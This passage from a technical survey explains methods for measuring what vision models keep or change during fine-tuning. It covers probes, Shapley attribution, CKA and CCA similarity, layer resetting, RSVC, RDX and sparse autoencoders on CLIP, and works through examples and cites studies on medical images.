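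The researchers passed the pictures through DINOv3, a vision transformer pretrained without labels, and fitted linear probes to predict 12 position coordinates. They tested each probe on new pictures in the same style and on pictures in the other style, after subtracting each style's average representation. For comparison, they repeated the test on the same network with random weights. The table gives the mean correlation between predicted and true positions, and the R² across styles after a correction to the probe's scale:

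| Weights | Correlation within a style | Correlation across styles | R² across styles after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.16 and 0.31 |
| Random | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.01 and 0.02 |

The two R² values are for the two directions of transfer. The pretrained network's correlation was about 0.4 higher than the random network's, both within and across styles, and Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that what pretraining adds does not depend on the style. The comparison with random weights matters because a probe can extract a lot from a random network that has enough neurons. In the team's simulation, random features about 100 neurons wide were enough for almost perfect predictions.

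Errors of scale don't affect correlation. If the true positions are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and a probe predicts 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, the correlation is 1 even though every prediction is twice the true value. These errors do lower R², which equals 1 minus the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of the true positions' squared deviations from their mean. Here R² is 1 − 0.56/0.08 = −6. Halving the predictions would raise it to 1.

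Across styles, the uncorrected R² fell as low as −58.8. The team used half of the pictures in the new style to rescale the probe's output, which raised R² to the values in the table. Scale was therefore a large part of the problem, but the corrected values were far below the 0.82 that probes achieved within a style. Since probes trained within each style worked well, the positions were still available in the representation, and the remaining loss probably came from changes in the directions that encode them.

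A correlation of 0.65 therefore does not establish that a classifier trained on one style will work on the other. Rescaling also requires known positions in the new style. The experiment did not give DINOv3 a task of its own, so it does not show whether changes in these directions cause errors.

### Dividing a fall in accuracy among changes in the data

Several features of the data may change together, and the analyst may want to know how much each contributed to a fall in accuracy. Suppose a model is right on 90% of pictures with plain backgrounds, 70% of bright cluttered ones and 30% of dark cluttered ones. In the source data, 20% of pictures are cluttered, and 25% of the cluttered ones are dark. In the target data, these shares are 80% and 75%. If the accuracy within each group stays the same, the overall accuracy depends only on the two shares:

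| Share of cluttered pictures | Share of cluttered pictures that are dark | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Source (20%) | Source (25%) | 84% |
| Target (80%) | Source (25%) | 66% |
| Source (20%) | Target (75%) | 80% |
| Target (80%) | Target (75%) | 50% |

The total fall is 34 percentage points. Clutter accounts for 18 points if it changes first and 30 if it changes second, because dark clutter is worse than bright clutter. Darkness accounts for 4 points if it changes first and 16 if it changes second. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages over the two orders and assigns 24 points to clutter and 10 to darkness, which add up to the full 34.

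*SHAPSHIFT*, by Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues (2026), uses this calculation to explain changes in a model's average prediction, such as the share of loans it approves. It takes its subgroups from the splits of a decision tree. Each factor is a conditional share, such as the share of dark pictures among cluttered ones, so the analyst can change one without adjusting the others. In one example, a model's predicted rate of malignant breast tumours fell by 25.3 percentage points between earlier and later cases. A change in a single measurement of the cells explained most of the fall.

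The average prediction can change without a fall in accuracy, since the later cases may really have included fewer malignant tumours. But Bewley and colleagues note that the method could explain changes in the average of other quantities. If an analyst scores each labelled example 1 when the model is right and 0 when it is wrong, the average is the accuracy, so the method could also explain a fall in accuracy.

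Some earlier methods divide changes in performance directly. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues adapted a method by Budhathoki and colleagues that requires a known causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which. A 2024 method by Feng and colleagues needs only a division of the features into two groups. A 2023 method by Cai and colleagues requires even fewer assumptions and separates the loss due to covariate shift from the loss due to concept shift.

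The example above assumes that accuracy within each group stays the same. If accuracy on plain pictures also fell from 90% to 80%, changes in the shares could not explain that part of the loss. For models other than single decision trees, SHAPSHIFT puts this kind of change in a separate "unexplained" term. Over 250 shifts in US census data, the term averaged less than 6% of the change in prediction for every type of model tested.

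For a model made of many trees, SHAPSHIFT analyses each tree and keeps the one that leaves the least change unexplained. A small unexplained term does not guarantee that the explanation is unique, because another tree might divide the same change among different subgroups and leave almost as little unexplained.

To apply the method to photographs, the analyst would first need meaningful subgroups. Bewley and colleagues suggest that visual concepts could define them. The latents of a sparse autoencoder could provide these concepts, if the latents are named accurately.

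### Changing the suspected concept

Even a large Shapley value for clutter would not prove that clutter causes errors, because cluttered pictures may also be blurrier. To test whether it does, the analyst has to change only the clutter. The most direct way is to photograph the same phones with the same webcam and lighting, once on a clear desk and once on a cluttered one, and compare the error rates. Editing the clutter out of existing pictures would take less work, but the edits could leave traces that affect the model.

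This experiment would show whether clutter in the picture matters, but not whether a particular latent carries the effect. To test the latent, the analyst changes it inside the network. Suppose it has strength z on a misclassified webcam picture and a typical strength s on shop photographs of the same class. If d is the latent's direction, the analyst replaces the representation h with

h′ = h + (s − z)d

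and runs the remaining layers as usual. With z = 5 and s = 1, this subtracts 4d and leaves the rest of the representation alone, including anything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

The analyst then counts how many answers change from wrong to right and from right to wrong. As a baseline, the analyst makes changes of the same size along randomly chosen latents. If changing the clutter latent corrects 40 of 100 errors and changing a random latent corrects about three, the clutter latent probably contributes to many of the errors. Raising it on shop photographs should then produce similar errors. Some of these altered representations may be unlike any that real pictures produce, so the result is more convincing if the photographs of clear and cluttered desks show the same effect.

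The same test can address Karmacharya and colleagues' warning about layers. If restoring an edge latent in layer 4 corrects the answer and also removes the mismatch in layer 10, the earlier mismatch caused the later one. If nothing changes, the concept may still be responsible, because several latents can encode clutter and the analyst has changed only one.

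## Layer-by-layer similarity before and after fine-tuning

Changing one latent tests one concept in one model. To measure how much fine-tuning changed a model overall, analysts usually start with a coarser comparison. They run the same images through the source and target models and score how similar the two representations are at each layer. Researchers have often treated a high score as evidence of feature reuse. Several studies also trained networks from random weights, which could not have inherited any features, so we can use their results to check this interpretation.

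### Centred kernel alignment

In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues compared images so that they didn't have to match neurons between models. They measured how similar each pair of images is in each model's representation, then checked whether the two sets of similarities agree. Kempf and colleagues used the resulting score, CKA, to compare doodles with other styles.

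To compute the linear version, the analyst puts each layer's activations in a table with one row per image and one column per neuron. X is the table for the source model and Y the table for the target model. They must list the same images in the same order, but they can have different numbers of neurons. After subtracting each column's average, the analyst calculates

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

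where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Each entry of YᵀX multiplies one target neuron's activations by one source neuron's and adds up the products over all the images, so the numerator is large when neurons in the two models rise and fall together. The denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1.

Suppose the inputs are four webcam pictures: a bike on a light background, a bike on a dark one, a phone on a light one and a phone on a dark one. The source layer has one neuron, with activations a = (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates bikes from phones. The target layer has the same neuron and another, b = (1, −1, 1, −1), which separates light backgrounds from dark. The activations of each neuron average zero, so they need no centering. Since a·a = 4 and a·b = 0, YᵀX has the entries 4 and 0, and the numerator is 16. XᵀX is 4. YᵀY has two 4s on its diagonal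 and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is √32 ≈ 5.66. CKA is therefore 16/(4 × 5.66) ≈ 0.71.

The target layer in this example keeps everything in the source layer and adds feature b. If the source layer had both features and the target layer lost b, CKA would also be 0.71, because swapping X and Y does not change the formula. CKA also depends on the strength of b. It is 0.97 when b is half as strong and 0.24 when b is twice as strong, although a is intact in every case.

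Rotating a layer's activations doesn't change the CKA score. If the two target neurons computed (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, neither would separate bikes from phones on its own, but the score would still be 0.71. Reordering the neurons is a special case of rotation. The score also doesn't depend on overall scale, so it stays the same if every activation in a layer is multiplied by ten.

CKA is still in use. *RL's Razor* (2025), which compares how much different training methods make a model forget, defines it in an equivalent form. The paper also defines a variant that counts only pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both representations.

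Analysts often compute CKA between every layer of the source model and every layer of the target model and display the scores as a heat map. If the rows are source layers and the columns are target layers, the diagonal compares each layer before and after fine-tuning. A diagonal that starts bright and fades towards the output means fine-tuning mostly changed the later layers. A bright cell at source layer 6 and target layer 3 means the images are arranged similarly after three layers of the target model and six layers of the source model.

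Early layers can change less than later ones even when training starts from random weights, as Goerttler and Obermayer (2022) found with a small convolutional network in *Similarity of Pre-trained and Fine-tuned Representations*. Higher similarity in the early layers before and after fine-tuning therefore does not by itself establish that they were transferred successfully. They advise comparing any such pattern with another training set-up before interpreting it.

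### Canonical correlation and Procrustes distance

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is an older way to compare two layers. It finds a weighted sum of the neurons in each layer so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible over the images. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until there are as many pairs as neurons in the smaller layer. The score is the average of these correlations. In the example of the four webcam pictures, the score is 1 because the source layer's only feature is also in the target layer, and the strength of b doesn't affect the score.

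CCA gives meaningful results only when there are more images than neurons in the layer. Kornblith and colleagues proved that this holds for any measure that, like CCA, is unaffected by stretching individual directions. With only the webcam pictures of one class, for example, CCA would give a perfect similarity score to the fifth layers of almost any two AlexNets. Before applying CCA, a variant called SVCCA uses PCA to discard the directions along which the activations vary least.

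Procrustes distance measures the mismatch between two tables. The analyst centres both tables, scales each to a total size of 1, rotates one to fit the other as closely as possible, and adds up the squared differences that remain. A perfect fit gives 0, and the four pictures give 2 − 2 × 0.71 ≈ 0.59. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) credits the method for finding the best rotation to a 1966 paper by Peter Schönemann.

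### Chest X-rays, clipart and doodles

In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang combined CKA with several other tests. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet separately on chest X-rays, photographs of objects, clipart and doodles, with 50,000 training images for each. They also trained a ResNet-50 from random weights on each set, the baseline missing from Ma and colleagues' study.

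The block-shuffling experiment used blocks ranging from the whole 224×224-pixel image down to single pixels. The most extreme version also shuffled the red, green and blue values separately. On unshuffled clipart, the fine-tuned network reached 74.3% accuracy and the network trained without pretraining reached 57.9%, so the gain from pretraining was 22% of the fine-tuned network's accuracy. As the blocks got smaller, this share shrank for photographs and clipart but not for doodles, which look so unlike ImageNet pictures that there may have been few features to reuse.

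Smaller blocks also greatly slowed training from random weights, while fine-tuned networks learned at a fairly steady pace, even on shuffled single pixels.

The researchers next compared mistakes. For each pair of networks trained on clipart, they counted the test images that both got wrong and those that only one got wrong:

| Pair of networks | Both wrong | Only one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Two fine-tuned | 3,165 | 1,203 |
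| Two from random weights | 5,359 | 1,631 |
| One of each | 3,263 | 3,461 |

The two fine-tuned networks disagreed on the fewest images, and the same was true for all five diseases in the X-ray data. Neyshabur and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned networks make similar mistakes because they have similar features. But the fine-tuned clipart networks also made fewer mistakes in total. About 16% of each one's mistakes were on images that the other got right, compared with about 13% for the networks trained from random weights, so by this measure the fine-tuned networks' mistakes were slightly less alike.

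CKA gave a clearer difference. These are the scores on chest X-rays, from the first layer to the last of the network's four main blocks:

| Pair of networks | First layer | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned and pretrained | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Two fine-tuned | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Fine-tuned and from random weights | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.0003 | 0.08 |
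| Two from random weights | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.04 |

Similarity to the pretrained network fell steadily with depth, from 0.62 to 0.05, which fits Yosinski and colleagues' finding that later features are more specific to the task. At every depth, the two fine-tuned networks resembled each other more than they resembled the pretrained network. In block 1, they scored 0.82 with each other and 0.46 with the pretrained network, so fine-tuning probably changed both in much the same way. Training on the same X-rays doesn't explain this similarity by itself, since networks that started from random weights had scores close to zero. The paper concludes that the fine-tuned networks reuse the same features.

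Similarity does not always fall with depth. On clipart, similarity to the pretrained network went from 0.33 in the first layer to 0.15 in block 3, then rose to 0.50 in block 4. Clipart shows everyday objects, as ImageNet does, so more of the late features may have remained useful.

It is harder to explain why two networks trained from random weights scored below 0.01 at every depth on clipart, even though they shared most of their mistakes. Kornblith and colleagues, using other networks, had found that CKA could reliably match the layers of networks with different random starts. The size of a CKA score may therefore depend heavily on the type of network and the details of the calculation, so comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons between studies.

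Neyshabur and colleagues also compared the networks' weights. They tested networks on the straight line between two trained networks' weights, Θ and Θ′, using the weights (1 − λ)Θ + λΘ′ for λ between 0 and 1. Performance dropped sharply between two networks trained from random weights, even if both had started from the same ones. Researchers call such a drop a barrier. There was generally no barrier between two fine-tuned networks, and some networks on the line did slightly better than either of the original two. This held even for networks fine-tuned on different kinds of image, such as clipart and photographs.

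Averaging weights usually works badly when the two networks' neurons do not correspond. The lack of a barrier therefore suggests that fine-tuned networks largely keep their inherited neuron order, as Ma and colleagues' matches for bikes also suggested. The representation can still change greatly without a barrier, as the score of 0.05 in block 4 shows.

In the last experiment, the team fine-tuned from earlier points in pretraining. The network's ImageNet accuracy jumped at epochs 30 and 60, when the team lowered the learning rate, but starting just after a jump was hardly better than starting just before it. For doodles, starting later than about epoch 10 did not improve final accuracy any further. A source model's accuracy on its own task is thus an imperfect guide to how useful its weights will be for another task.

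### The dispute over medical images

A diagnosis from a chest X-ray may depend on a small patch of unusual texture, whereas most ImageNet photographs have one obvious subject. Starting medical classifiers from ImageNet weights was nevertheless standard practice in 2019. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) found that the benefit was small. On about 250,000 retinal photographs, pretraining raised a ResNet-50's AUROC for a diabetic eye disease from 96.4% to 96.7%. A network with less than a twentieth as many weights reached 95.8% with or without pretraining.

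The team used CCA to measure how similar each layer was before and after training on the retinal photographs. The similarity was clearly higher for networks that started from pretrained weights than for those that started from random weights, but only in the lowest two layers or blocks. Large networks changed little in their lowest layers even when they started from random weights, so high similarity there was partly due to the network's size.

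Raghu and colleagues then tested how much of the benefit of pretraining depends on the features. They replaced each layer's pretrained weights with random ones that had the same mean and variance, which keeps the scale of the weights but destroys the features. With 10,000 training images, a ResNet-50 reached 93.3% from ordinary random weights, 94.4% from the rescaled random weights and 94.8% from the pretrained weights. Scale alone therefore accounted for about 1.1 of the 1.5 percentage points gained from pretraining. The rescaled weights also made training faster, which may explain part of the speed-up that Neyshabur and colleagues saw on shuffled pixels.

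In another test, the team copied the pretrained weights into only the lowest layers and initialized the rest randomly. Copying the first layer alone gave the largest single increase in training speed. Filling that layer with artificial stripe and edge detectors worked equally well, so the benefit was not specific to ImageNet.

Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*, repeated the test of rescaled weights with four kinds of network on five medical datasets. The table gives results for ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. The measure is AUROC for the X-rays and recall for the skin lesions:

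| Network and data | Number of images | Random weights | Scale only | Pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, chest X-rays | 224,316 | 0.796 | 0.794 | 0.800 |
| ResNet-50, skin lesions | 25,331 | 0.664 | 0.635 | 0.795 |
| DeiT-S, chest X-rays | 224,316 | 0.740 | 0.734 | 0.792 |
| DeiT-S, skin lesions | 25,331 | 0.576 | 0.607 | 0.824 |

The first row agrees with *Transfusion*, since pretraining barely helped. In the other three rows it helped a lot, and most or all of the gain disappeared when the network started with only the scale of the pretrained weights. Matsoukas and colleagues conclude that Raghu's team had studied a special case, convolutional networks on large datasets unlike ImageNet. Convolutional networks are built on the assumption that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing anywhere in the picture. A vision transformer has to learn much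 of this from data, and even 224,316 X-rays may be too few.

Every network was tested on every dataset, so the evidence on architecture is strong. The evidence on distance between domains is weaker because the datasets further from ImageNet were also larger. Matsoukas and colleagues measured each dataset's Fréchet distance from ImageNet. The three closest datasets, at 141 to 160, were the three smallest, with at most 25,331 images each. The two furthest, at 181 and 202, each had more than 220,000 images.

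The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of domain distance from that of dataset size. When Raghu and colleagues varied only size, by cutting the retinal set to 5,000 images, the gain from pretraining a ResNet-50 rose from 0.3 to 2.4 percentage points. A similar experiment on small samples of the chest X-rays would help show how much distance matters.

The useful layers also differed between architectures. Matsoukas and colleagues copied pretrained weights up to a chosen depth and gave the remaining layers random weights of the same scale as the pretrained ones. Copying the first few layers improved DeiT-S sharply, but copying more added little. On small datasets, the convolutional networks improved by a similar amount with each additional block copied.

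The CKA heat maps roughly agreed. Similarity before and after fine-tuning was highest in the early and middle layers of DeiT-S, but extended through all except the final layers of ResNet-50. When DeiT-S started with only the scale of the pretrained weights, its early layers came to resemble layers from across the first half of the network that had inherited the weights themselves. The team thinks training was pushing a few layers to learn what the other network had inherited.

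### Low similarity after successful transfer

Zu, Xie and colleagues (2025) found, in *Pre-trained Models Succeed in Medical Imaging with Representation Similarity Degradation*, that transfer can succeed without high similarity to the pretrained model, so feature reuse does not always leave representations largely intact. They fine-tuned three vision transformers on medical images: one pretrained on labelled ImageNet images, one on captioned images (OpenCLIP) and one on unlabelled images (DINOv2). On a set of skin lesion images, similarity to the pretrained model, measured by CKA, fell steeply early in fine-tuning. It generally ended below 0.4 for the first two models and below 0.45 for DINOv2.

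The team also tested how well the fine-tuned models could still classify ImageNet pictures, using the labels of each picture's nearest neighbours in the representation. The model pretrained on labels was right 71.7% of the time, OpenCLIP 23.4% and DINOv2 5.9%. All three had low similarity scores, yet they kept very different amounts of their old ability. One reason may be that the paper defines similarity on the fine-tuning images, and a score on skin lesions need not reflect how a model's representation of birds has changed.

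A companion paper, *Keeping Representation Similarity in Finetuning for Medical Image Analysis* (Zu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), includes the baseline needed to interpret such scores. It reports CKA between a pretrained vision transformer and two other networks, one fine-tuned from it and one trained from scratch. Over five medical datasets, CKA averaged 0.52 for the fine-tuned network and 0.45 for the one trained from scratch. The network trained from scratch was closer to the pretrained one on a set of colon images and on skin lesions (0.36 against 0.32), though on skin lesions it was far less accurate than the fine-tuned network (66.9% against 84.6%). Since it inherited nothing from the pretrained network, much of the similarity must come from the images or the architecture. For example, any two networks may separate bright pictures from dark ones.

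The same paper introduces RepSim, a fine-tuning method that penalises changes in how features vary together but lets the network rotate them. RepSim raised the average CKA from 0.52 to 0.68 and lowered the average performance score only from 72.0 to 71.0. Ordinary fine-tuning had evidently changed the features more than the medical tasks required. A low CKA is therefore poor evidence that the old features were useless for the new task.

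Goerttler and Obermayer pretrained a small network on CIFAR-10, a set of pictures in ten classes, then fine-tuned it on 5,000 further pictures from the same set. With the correct labels, the early layers hardly changed. With random labels, which the network could only memorise, the pretrained features were clearly useless, and the early layers changed a great deal. The final representation was more similar to the one the network had before pretraining, when its weights were random, than to the pretrained one. Goerttler and Obermayer say that the network had "unlearned" the structure it could not use. Fine-tuning on house numbers changed the early layers more than fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 with correct labels did, but much less than fine-tuning with random labels.

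The pictures came from the same distribution whether the labels were correct or random, so the labels caused the difference. It is less certain that the network lost information about the original classes, because CKA can fall when a feature vanishes or when other features grow, as b did in the four-picture example. Fitting a linear probe for the original classes before and after fine-tuning would help distinguish these two cases.

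### Freezing and resetting layers

To find out which parts of a representation the predictions depend on, researchers change the images by block shuffling, or change the network by freezing and resetting, and then measure accuracy. A similarity score cannot establish this dependence.

In a freezing test, the researcher keeps the source model's weights fixed and trains only a new final layer. Liu, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Deep Representations*, compared this with fine-tuning the whole network, starting from ImageNet weights:

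| Target data | Test error, frozen | Test error, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Webcam pictures | 0.45% | 0.45% |
| Common objects (Caltech-101) | 6.24% | 4.57% |
| Car models | 24.2% | 13.95% |
| Bird species | 35.10% | 21.04% |

The pretrained features were already sufficient for the webcam pictures. Fine-tuning changed the weights, and may well have changed the representation too, but the error stayed the same. For cars and birds, a frozen network could still classify most of the pictures, but the network needed to adapt its features to do well. CKA between the pretrained and fine-tuned networks could not have shown whether a change in the representation was necessary.

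In a resetting test, the researcher returns one layer of the finished target model to its earlier weights, leaves the others unchanged, and measures accuracy without further training. Zhang, Bengio and Singer introduced the test in *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019) for networks trained from scratch, where the earlier weights are random. They call a layer critical if resetting it greatly reduces accuracy and ambient if resetting it makes almost no difference. In a small network for handwritten digits, only the first layer was critical. How far a layer's weights had moved during training did not clearly predict whether it was critical.

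In a fine-tuned model, the earlier weights are the source model's, so the test can identify layers that needed to change. If accuracy holds after a layer is reset, its source weights are still good enough. When Matsoukas and colleagues reset their medical networks layer by layer, the networks with pretrained weights had few critical layers. The difference from networks that inherited only the scale of the weights was smallest for ResNet-50 on the two largest datasets, where pretraining had also helped least. Neyshabur and colleagues found that layers became more critical towards the output, and that the final classification layer was critical in fine-tuned networks, as they had expected.

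A layer may also survive a reset because it contributes little to the answer. Researchers can check this by replacing its weights with new random ones, which Zhang and colleagues call re-randomisation. In their digit network, re-randomising any layer reduced accuracy to chance, even if the layer had survived a reset. In ResNets, however, many blocks survived both tests. Each block adds its output to a copy of its input, and the copy can carry most of the information past a block that does nothing useful. The best evidence of feature reuse is therefore that accuracy holds when a layer is reset to its source weights but falls when the layer is given random ones.

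A layer can be critical even if its source features were suitable for the target task. The later layers may have adapted to its new output, so restoring its old weights creates a mismatch. Briefly retraining the later layers after the reset would test this. If accuracy recovers, the source features were usable.

The opposite error can occur when several layers make the same correction. Resetting one of them does no harm because the others still make the correction, but resetting them all removes it. Zhang and colleagues found that resetting every ambient layer of a ResNet-152 at once gave poor results, although resetting them one at a time had little effect. With a better choice of layers, they could reset about half of the network at once with a much smaller loss of performance. Testing whether a target model still relies on a whole group of inherited layers therefore requires resetting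 the group together.

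## Finding the visual concepts that two models share

Freezing and resetting layers can show that a target model still works with inherited features, but neither these tests nor a similarity score can show what those features are. In the four-picture example, CKA would still be 0.71 if the added feature separated new bikes and phones from old ones instead of light backgrounds from dark. To find out whether the target model still detects bicycle wheels, an analyst has to compare the models one visual concept at a time.

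### Predicting one model's concepts from another's activations

In *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) extract concepts from each model separately and then test whether the other model has them too. Their method, RSVC, handles one class at a time. To compare two models on bikes, the analyst collects the pictures that either model labels as bikes, rightly or wrongly, and cuts each one into 16 patches, because a patch is more likely than a whole picture to show just one concept.

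Running the patches through a model gives a table of activations A, with one row per patch and one column per neuron. RSVC approximates it as the product of two smaller tables:

A ≈ UW.

Each row of W represents a concept as a direction in activation space. The corresponding column of U gives that concept's strength in every patch. Strengths can't be negative, so the method builds each patch by adding concepts. The team used ten concepts per class. To interpret a concept, the analyst looks at the patches where it is strongest.

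The next step is to match the two models' concepts. The simplest way is to correlate their strengths over the same patches, but this can miss a concept that one model splits in two. Suppose model 1 has a single concept for a dog's ears and snout, while model 2 has a separate concept for each. On three patches showing an ear, a snout and neither, the combined concept has strengths of 1, 1 and 0, and the ear concept has strengths of 1, 0 and 0. Their correlation is only 0.5, even though adding the strengths of model 2's two concepts would reproduce those of the combined concept exactly.

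RSVC therefore fits a regression that predicts the strength of each concept in one model from all the neurons in the other, with a penalty that favours few neurons. The similarity score for a concept is the correlation between its predicted and true strengths on new images. In the example, this score would be 1. RSVC repeats the calculation in the other direction, since the target model may have a concept that the source model lacks.

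A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because a model could encode a concept in a way that a weighted sum of a few neurons can't capture.

The true and predicted concepts can also share their strongest patches even when the rest differ. RSVC therefore displays the patches on which the prediction is much too high or much too low. For example, a ResNet-50 had a concept for hands lifting a barbell. Predictions of this concept from a small vision transformer were too high on pictures of weight plates and too low on pictures with people, so the team concluded that the transformer had no feature for hands lifting weights.

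### Whether a missing concept affects predictions

A concept that only one model has may not affect that model's answers. RSVC estimates how much each concept contributes to the class score, much as Layer Conductance does for each neuron. It also includes a test in which the analyst replaces one concept's true strengths with those predicted from the other model, rebuilds the activations, and runs the final layer. For comparison, the analyst repeats the test with strengths predicted from the model's own activations.

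In four pairs of image models, most concepts had a similarity above about 0.6. Replacing an important concept changed the class probabilities more when its similarity was lower, while replacing an unimportant one had no effect. The replacement test is useful because, unlike CKA, it connects a difference in representation to a difference in output.

To check RSVC against a known difference, the researchers trained two ResNet-18 networks on bird photographs, some with a small pink square added. In the first network's training data, the square appeared on 70% of the pictures of the common eider, a duck, so it helped to identify the species. In the second network's data, it appeared on half of the pictures of every species, so it didn't help. Both networks were about 34% accurate. The first network had a concept for the pink square, and that concept's similarity score with the second network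 was close to zero. Two other concepts, the duck's black-and-white pattern and a water background, had very high scores, so RSVC had found the specific difference between the networks.

In another experiment, the team found that models can share most of their concepts and still differ in accuracy. They trained a network without the 169 classes of waterbirds, froze it, and then trained a new final layer on all the birds. Its accuracy was 25%, compared with 34% for a network trained on all the classes. Yet the two networks' concepts differed only slightly more than those of two networks trained on the same data with different random seeds. An analyst who compared only the concepts might have considered the weaker network an adequate replacement.

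### Groups of images that only one model forms

When two models are nearly alike, separate dictionaries may contain almost the same concepts, so comparing them can miss the difference. *Representational Difference Explanations* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025), by the same team, demonstrates this with a small network trained to recognise the digits 3, 5 and 8. It compares an early version of the network, which was 94% accurate, with the final version, which was 98% accurate. For each concept, a factorisation like the one in RSVC produced a grid of the images where that concept was strongest. The grids looked the same for both versions because they showed easy digits, while the versions differed on awkward ones.

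Their alternative, RDX, looks for the differences directly. It needs no training and doesn't match neurons or concepts. For each picture, it ranks all the others by distance, so the nearest has rank 1. It does this in both models, which puts their distances on a common scale. If another picture has rank d₁ in model 1 and d₂ in model 2, RDX computes

G = tanh(γ(d₁ − d₂) / min(d₁, d₂)),

where tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. With γ = 0.1, a picture with ranks 1 and 101 gets a G of almost −1, while one with ranks 500 and 600 gets about −0.02. Both have moved 100 places, but only the first is a close neighbour in one model and not in the other.

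RDX then gives each pair of pictures an affinity of exp(−5G), averaged over the two directions. If G is the same in both directions, the affinity is about 148 for the first pair and 1.1 for the second. A clustering algorithm uses these affinities to find groups of pictures that are close together in model 1 and far apart in model 2. RDX discards the group with the lowest average affinity, because the models largely agree about it, and shows nine pictures from each remaining group. Swapping the models finds the groups that only model 2 forms.

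The team tested RDX on models they had altered in known ways. They trained one digit classifier with every 5 relabelled as a 3, and another with every 9 relabelled as a 4. Each model should then mix the two digits, and RDX's grids showed this in both cases. In a test on birds, the researchers represented each picture by 112 scores for visible traits, then deleted the score for spotted wings. The grids for the reduced representation mixed birds with and without spotted wings, while the grids for the complete representation showed mostly birds with spotted wings.

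The older methods did much worse. In the additional digit comparisons the team examined, at most two of six grids from k-means clustering or factorisation related to the known difference. Sparse autoencoders also misleadingly made the weaker version look better organised than the final one for the digits 3, 5 and 8. These autoencoders had only three or five latents, to match the number of grids shown, so they are a poor test of dictionaries with thousands of latents.

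RDX also did better on an automated measure, the share of picture pairs in a grid that are closer together in the intended model than in the other. This is weak evidence that RDX is better, because it chooses its pictures by almost the same criterion and the older methods do not. Unfocused grids can also score well. In one comparison, two versions of RDX both scored above 0.8, but all three grids from one version showed the known difference and only one of three from the other did. Kondapaneni and colleagues advise against optimising the measure and recommend looking at the grids as well.

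### Maples before and after fine-tuning

In one comparison, the team used CLIP as the source model and a version fine-tuned on iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs, as the target. The fine-tuned model's identifier suggests that its developers had also fine-tuned it on ImageNet, which could account for some of the differences. On four species of maple, a linear classifier was 75.2% accurate with CLIP's features and 79.6% with the fine-tuned model's.

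For each model, RDX produced five grids of pictures that only that model grouped together. In four of the fine-tuned model's five grids, all nine pictures were of one species. None of CLIP's grids was limited to one species. This suggests that fine-tuning led the model to group pictures more by species and less by traits such as leaf colour.

Only some of these differences mattered for classification. In a grid of young trees near rocks and water, the classifier correctly classified eight of nine pictures with the fine-tuned features and four of nine with CLIP's. In two grids of autumn leaves, both sets of features worked reasonably well. Nine pictures are too few for a reliable estimate, and RDX chose them because the two models represented them differently. The team acknowledges that more work is needed to link RDX's findings to performance.

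Before this comparison, the researchers linearly transformed one representation to maximize its CKA with the other. Without this transformation, RDX found a group of autumn maples in CLIP, but with it the group no longer appeared. Both models could represent the group, but the fine-tuned one gave it less weight. An analyst studying lost knowledge should therefore run RDX with and without the transformation, since a concept that appears only without it has probably been weakened, not lost.

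### One dictionary for CLIP before and after adaptation

Using one dictionary for both models removes the need to match their concepts afterwards. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, trained a sparse autoencoder called PatchSAE on CLIP and applied it to CLIP and to adapted versions of CLIP. Their CLIP model, ViT-B/16, represents each of a picture's 196 patches with 768 numbers. PatchSAE has 49,152 latents and is applied at the eleventh of 12 layers. Because it analyses each patch separately, it can show where in the picture a concept such as a dog's nose appears.

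The team first checked that the latents affect CLIP's answers on ImageNet. Replacing the layer's output with PatchSAE's reconstruction lowered accuracy from 68.25% to 64.82%, so the dictionary captures most but not all of what CLIP uses. Switching off every latent lowered accuracy to 0.1%, the chance level for 1,000 classes.

Switching off the latents most often active for each class reduced accuracy sharply, whereas switching off the same number of random latents had little effect until the number became large. The reverse test, which kept only a class's top latents, is harder to interpret because the choice of latents depends on the class and so may reveal part of the answer.

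Lim and colleagues then used MaPLe, an adaptation method that adds trainable vectors, called prompt tokens, to CLIP's image and text networks. CLIP's own weights stay frozen. On each of 11 datasets, they adapted the model to half of the classes and compared the most active latents before and after. The table gives average numbers of latents per class for five cases. In the last row, the classes are ones that MaPLe did not train on:

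| Data | Active in both | Active only before | Active only after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 11.24 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 84.85% | 87.26% |
| Flowers | 10.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 56.32% | 88.07% |
| Textures | 8.85 | 0.32 | 1.68 | 53.12% | 75.17% |
| Satellite images | 6.90 | 0.50 | 4.10 | 42.61% | 73.07% |
| Cars, untrained classes | 11.10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 66.46% | 60.63% |

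On flower images, accuracy rose by almost 32 percentage points while the top latents stayed nearly the same. The team concludes that most of the gain comes from new links between existing concepts and classes. The main exception was satellite images, where some class-specific latents became active only after adaptation.

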